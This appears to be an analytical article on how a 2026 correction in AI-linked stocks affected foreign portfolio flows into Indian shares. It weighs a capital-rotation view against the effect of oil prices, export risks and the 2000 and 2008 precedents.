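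The first half of 2026 fits the argument poorly. Foreigners sold a net $137 billion of Asian shares, the fastest pace in at least 16 years, according to AsiaOne's *Foreigners dump Asia stocks at record pace as AI winners get crowded* (2026). They sold in South Korea and Taiwan, the region's main AI markets, because prices there had risen so far. Suppose a fund has $20 of its $100 in Korean AI shares and they double. Those shares are now worth $40 out of $120, up from a fifth of the portfolio to a third, though the fund has moved no money out of India. It may then sell some of them to limit its risk.

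### What happened in October

The fund house cited October's share prices as evidence. The Nifty rose 1.9% and the Sensex 2.7%, while MSCI's emerging markets index fell 6.6%, Korea 16.2% and Taiwan 5.7%, according to IANS.

Prices alone don't show where money went. Free Press Journal's *FPIs Withdraw ₹34,843 Crore From Indian Equities In October* (2026) reported that foreigners sold a net ₹348 billion ($3.6 billion) of Indian shares that month, after selling slightly more in September. Indian institutions, such as mutual funds and insurers, bought much of what the foreigners sold.

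Foreign investors withdrew nearly $50 billion from shares across Asia in October because they worried about how fast the hyperscalers were spending cash and about tougher AI rules, according to The Star's *Foreign investors pull out US$50bil from Asian equities in October* (2026). Some may have moved their money into safer assets in the same country. In Korea, they sold a net $19.5 billion of shares but added about $5.5 billion to their bond holdings, according to figures in Xinhua's *Foreign investors sell S. Korean stocks for 2nd month in October* (2026).

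Optimism about AI also contributed to India's gain. The Nifty rose 2.8% in the week to 16 October, more than in the month as a whole. Indian IT shares rose 11.7% that week, partly on hopes of AI revenue. Foreigners were net sellers that week, according to IANS's *FPIs are selling but Indian equities not under foreign-investor stress* (2026). If IT companies make up about a tenth of the Nifty, they accounted for more than one percentage point of its rise that week.

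### The record inflow in November

The next table shows net foreign purchases of Indian shares, based on depository data in Free Press Journal and The New Indian Express' *Foreign investors pump $8.9 bn into D-Street in November* (2026). The January–June figure is the ten-month total minus the later months, and most dollar figures are approximate conversions.

| Period in 2026 | Billions of rupees | Billions of dollars |
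|---|---|---|
| January–June | −2,740 | −29 |
| July | +202 | +2.1 |
| August | +296 | +3.1 |
| September | −359 | −3.8 |
| October | −348 | −3.6 |
| November | +1,560 | +17 |
| 1–4 December | +127 | +1.4 |

November's total was more than double the previous monthly record, from November 2020. IANS's *FIIs pump record Rs 1.01 lakh crore into Indian equities in November* (2026) said the buying ended 16 straight months of foreign selling, which conflicts with the purchases in July and August. The 16-month count probably covers only trades on the stock exchanges, while depository data also include newly issued shares.

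By 23 November, MSCI's India index had gained 11% for the month and its emerging markets index had lost 10%, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易退潮下全球资金回流印度 11月流入超120亿美元创纪录* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

Much of the timing supports SBI Funds. The New Indian Express reported that the Nifty and Sensex each rose more than 2% on 6 November, the day after the US chip index fell 12%, while other Asian markets tumbled. On 20 November the S&P 500, the main US share index, fell 3.7% and entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a peak (*Asien-Schluss*, 2026). Foreigners still bought Indian shares on the next trading day. The closest thing to direct evidence of money returning from the AI trade is the buying of bank shares, which attracted the most money. *FPI Buying Hits Record ₹1.13 Lakh Crore In November* (Yadav, 2026) says foreigners had earlier sold those same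 shares to pay for AI investments.

Falling oil prices are a rival explanation. The US midterm elections that preceded the fall in AI shares also brought down oil prices. Brent crude fell from $115 a barrel in October to below $100. India imports nearly nine-tenths of its oil, so cheaper crude reduces its import bill, supports the rupee and slows inflation. Analysts also credited strong company profits.

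The chip index fell by more than 10% in both October and November, but foreigners sold Indian shares in October, when oil was expensive, and bought them in November, when it was cheaper. Oil may therefore have mattered at least as much as AI. But large funds can take weeks to move their money, and foreigners had already become net buyers in the last week of October, before the election. Two months of data are too few to separate the effects of oil and AI.

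The inflow may not last even if AI shares keep falling. Bank of America says actively managed global funds' holdings in India are still close to a record low relative to their benchmark index, 凤凰网 reports. These funds could buy more, but only until they catch up with the index. For example, if funds with $1 trillion raised India's share of their portfolios from 10% to 13%, they would buy $30 billion of Indian shares and then stop.

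Foreign investors' buying had already slowed by early December. About 95% of the first week's purchases came on the Monday, according to Free Press Journal's *FPIs Pump ₹12,733 Crore Into Indian Equities In December* (2026), and by the end of the week they were selling slightly more than they bought. They have still sold a net ₹1.26 trillion in 2026.

A record inflow into shares also does less for the Indian economy than its size suggests, because most of the money buys existing shares from other investors. Indian institutions sold a net ₹555 billion of shares in November, according to provisional data in IANS's *FII inflows in Indian markets reach Rs 1,29,579 crore in November* (2026). The economy gains mainly because the rupee strengthens and companies can raise money more easily when share prices are high.

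### The central bank's view

Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, raised the same possibility on 2 October, five weeks before the press reported SBI Mutual Fund's version. He said a correction in AI shares in advanced economies "may have a positive impact in terms of capital inflows", according to Dey (2026), in *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing*.

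In the same speech he warned that weaker AI investment or earnings could cause a sharp fall in asset prices, especially among companies in the AI supply chain. He listed stretched AI valuations, private credit, and borrowing by investment funds and other non-banks among five major risks to the global financial system. The last two could turn a fall in AI shares into a wider crisis, so his optimism about inflows applies only if the fall stays contained.

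Malhotra also worried about rising bond yields abroad, which he said would affect real interest rates in India. When US government bonds pay 5%, Indian assets have to offer more to attract foreign money. The RBI raised its main interest rate by half a percentage point in early December and made it easier for foreigners to buy Indian corporate bonds, according to Business Today's *RBI opens India's corporate bond market to foreign investors* (2026). Foreigners still took about ₹61 billion ($650 million) out of Indian bonds that week. An AI slowdown could help by lowering US yields, but probably not by much, since AI borrowing seems to have raised them only slightly.

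### Why Indian companies could lose

In August, Nuvama Research, part of an Indian brokerage, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from SBI Funds. Its argument, reported in webindia123's *AI capex slowdown could derail India's cyclical recovery, weigh on growth* (2026), is about company revenue rather than capital flows. Indian companies' sales were growing by about 20% a year and bank credit by about 15%. Nuvama attributed this growth partly to tax cuts and lower interest rates in India and partly to the global boom in commodities and AI capex.

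Data centers need copper, steel and electrical equipment, so the boom has supported their prices. Suppose an Indian steelmaker sells 1,000 tons at $600 a ton and the price falls to $500. It makes the same amount of steel, but its revenue drops by 17% and it needs smaller loans to pay for its stocks of ore and coal. Company sales and credit would then both grow more slowly. An AI slowdown would also weaken the recovery in world trade, which helped India's goods exports rise about 23% in the third quarter.

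Nuvama doubts that domestic demand could make up the difference. Household spending had not accelerated much despite tax cuts, property sales had weakened, and companies outside the power industry were investing little.

Nuvama's argument is stronger on revenue than on profits, because lower commodity prices hurt companies that sell metals but help those that buy them. Yadav reports that cheaper metals made investors keener on Indian carmakers in November. Nuvama itself describes India as a limited beneficiary of the AI boom, which should also limit India's losses in a slowdown.

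Still, Nuvama's concern matters for capital flows because foreigners were buying Indian shares partly for the companies' profits. The investment bank Jefferies expects profits at the companies in MSCI's India index to grow by 16% in the year to March 2027. If weaker exports reduced that growth, India would lose one of its attractions just as money was leaving AI.

The fall in AI share prices in November didn't test Nuvama's argument, because the hyperscalers were still spending at a record pace and planning to spend more in 2027. There was no reason yet for Indian exporters to lose orders.

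### What happened in earlier crashes

Foreign investors behaved very differently in the dotcom crash and the 2008 financial crisis.

| | 2000–02 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in the Sensex | about 56% | about 60% |
| Net foreign purchases of Indian shares | about +$5 billion over three years | about −$12 billion |

Foreign flows are a poor guide to how Indian share prices will move. After the dotcom crash, foreigners kept buying Indian shares every year, yet the Sensex lost more than half its value between February 2000 and September 2001. Indian software and media shares had soared along with the Nasdaq, and a stock-market fraud in India made the fall worse. In October 2026, foreigners sold Indian shares and prices rose.

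Foreign purchases rose sharply in 2003, to more than $6 billion, and Indian shares gained over 70% that year. This supports SBI Funds' view that investors look for new markets after a boom ends, but people who bought Indian shares in 2000 waited more than three years for the foreign money to arrive.

In 2008 India had almost no exposure to American mortgages, much as it has little exposure to AI now, but foreigners still sold Indian shares. Investment funds had lost access to credit and their clients were asking for their money back, so the funds sold whatever they could, including shares in countries that had nothing to do with the problem. The rupee fell from about 39 to the dollar to about 50, which added to foreigners' losses. In 2009 foreigners bought about $17 billion of Indian shares, more than they had sold.

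### Rotation or panic?

The size of a fall in AI shares matters less for India than whether it forces investors to raise cash. If a fund's managers decide that AI shares are too expensive, they can sell some and buy shares in Indian banks. If the fund's clients withdraw a fifth of their money, it has to sell a fifth of its holdings, and Indian shares that have just gone up are an easy choice. Although share prices fell steeply in November, lenders kept lending and AI companies kept paying their debts, so most funds could still choose what to sell.

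SBI Mutual Fund's view is most likely to prove right if AI shares fall over months, credit remains available and oil stays cheap. If hyperscalers cut their spending without a financial crisis, India could receive more foreign money while its exporters lose sales, in which case both SBI Mutual Fund and Nuvama would be partly right. If large borrowers default and lenders pull back, foreign investors would probably sell first and return a year or more later, as they did in 2008 and 2009.

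India is better protected against foreign selling than it was in 2008. Foreigners sold about $31 billion of Indian shares in the first ten months of 2026, roughly 0.6% of the market's value, and the Nifty was down 15% at its worst point of the year. In 2008 they sold about the same proportion and the market lost half its value. The global crisis explains part of the difference, but Indian mutual funds are also much larger now and have bought steadily with households' monthly savings. Many of those households began investing after 2020, however, and have never been through a long fall in share prices.
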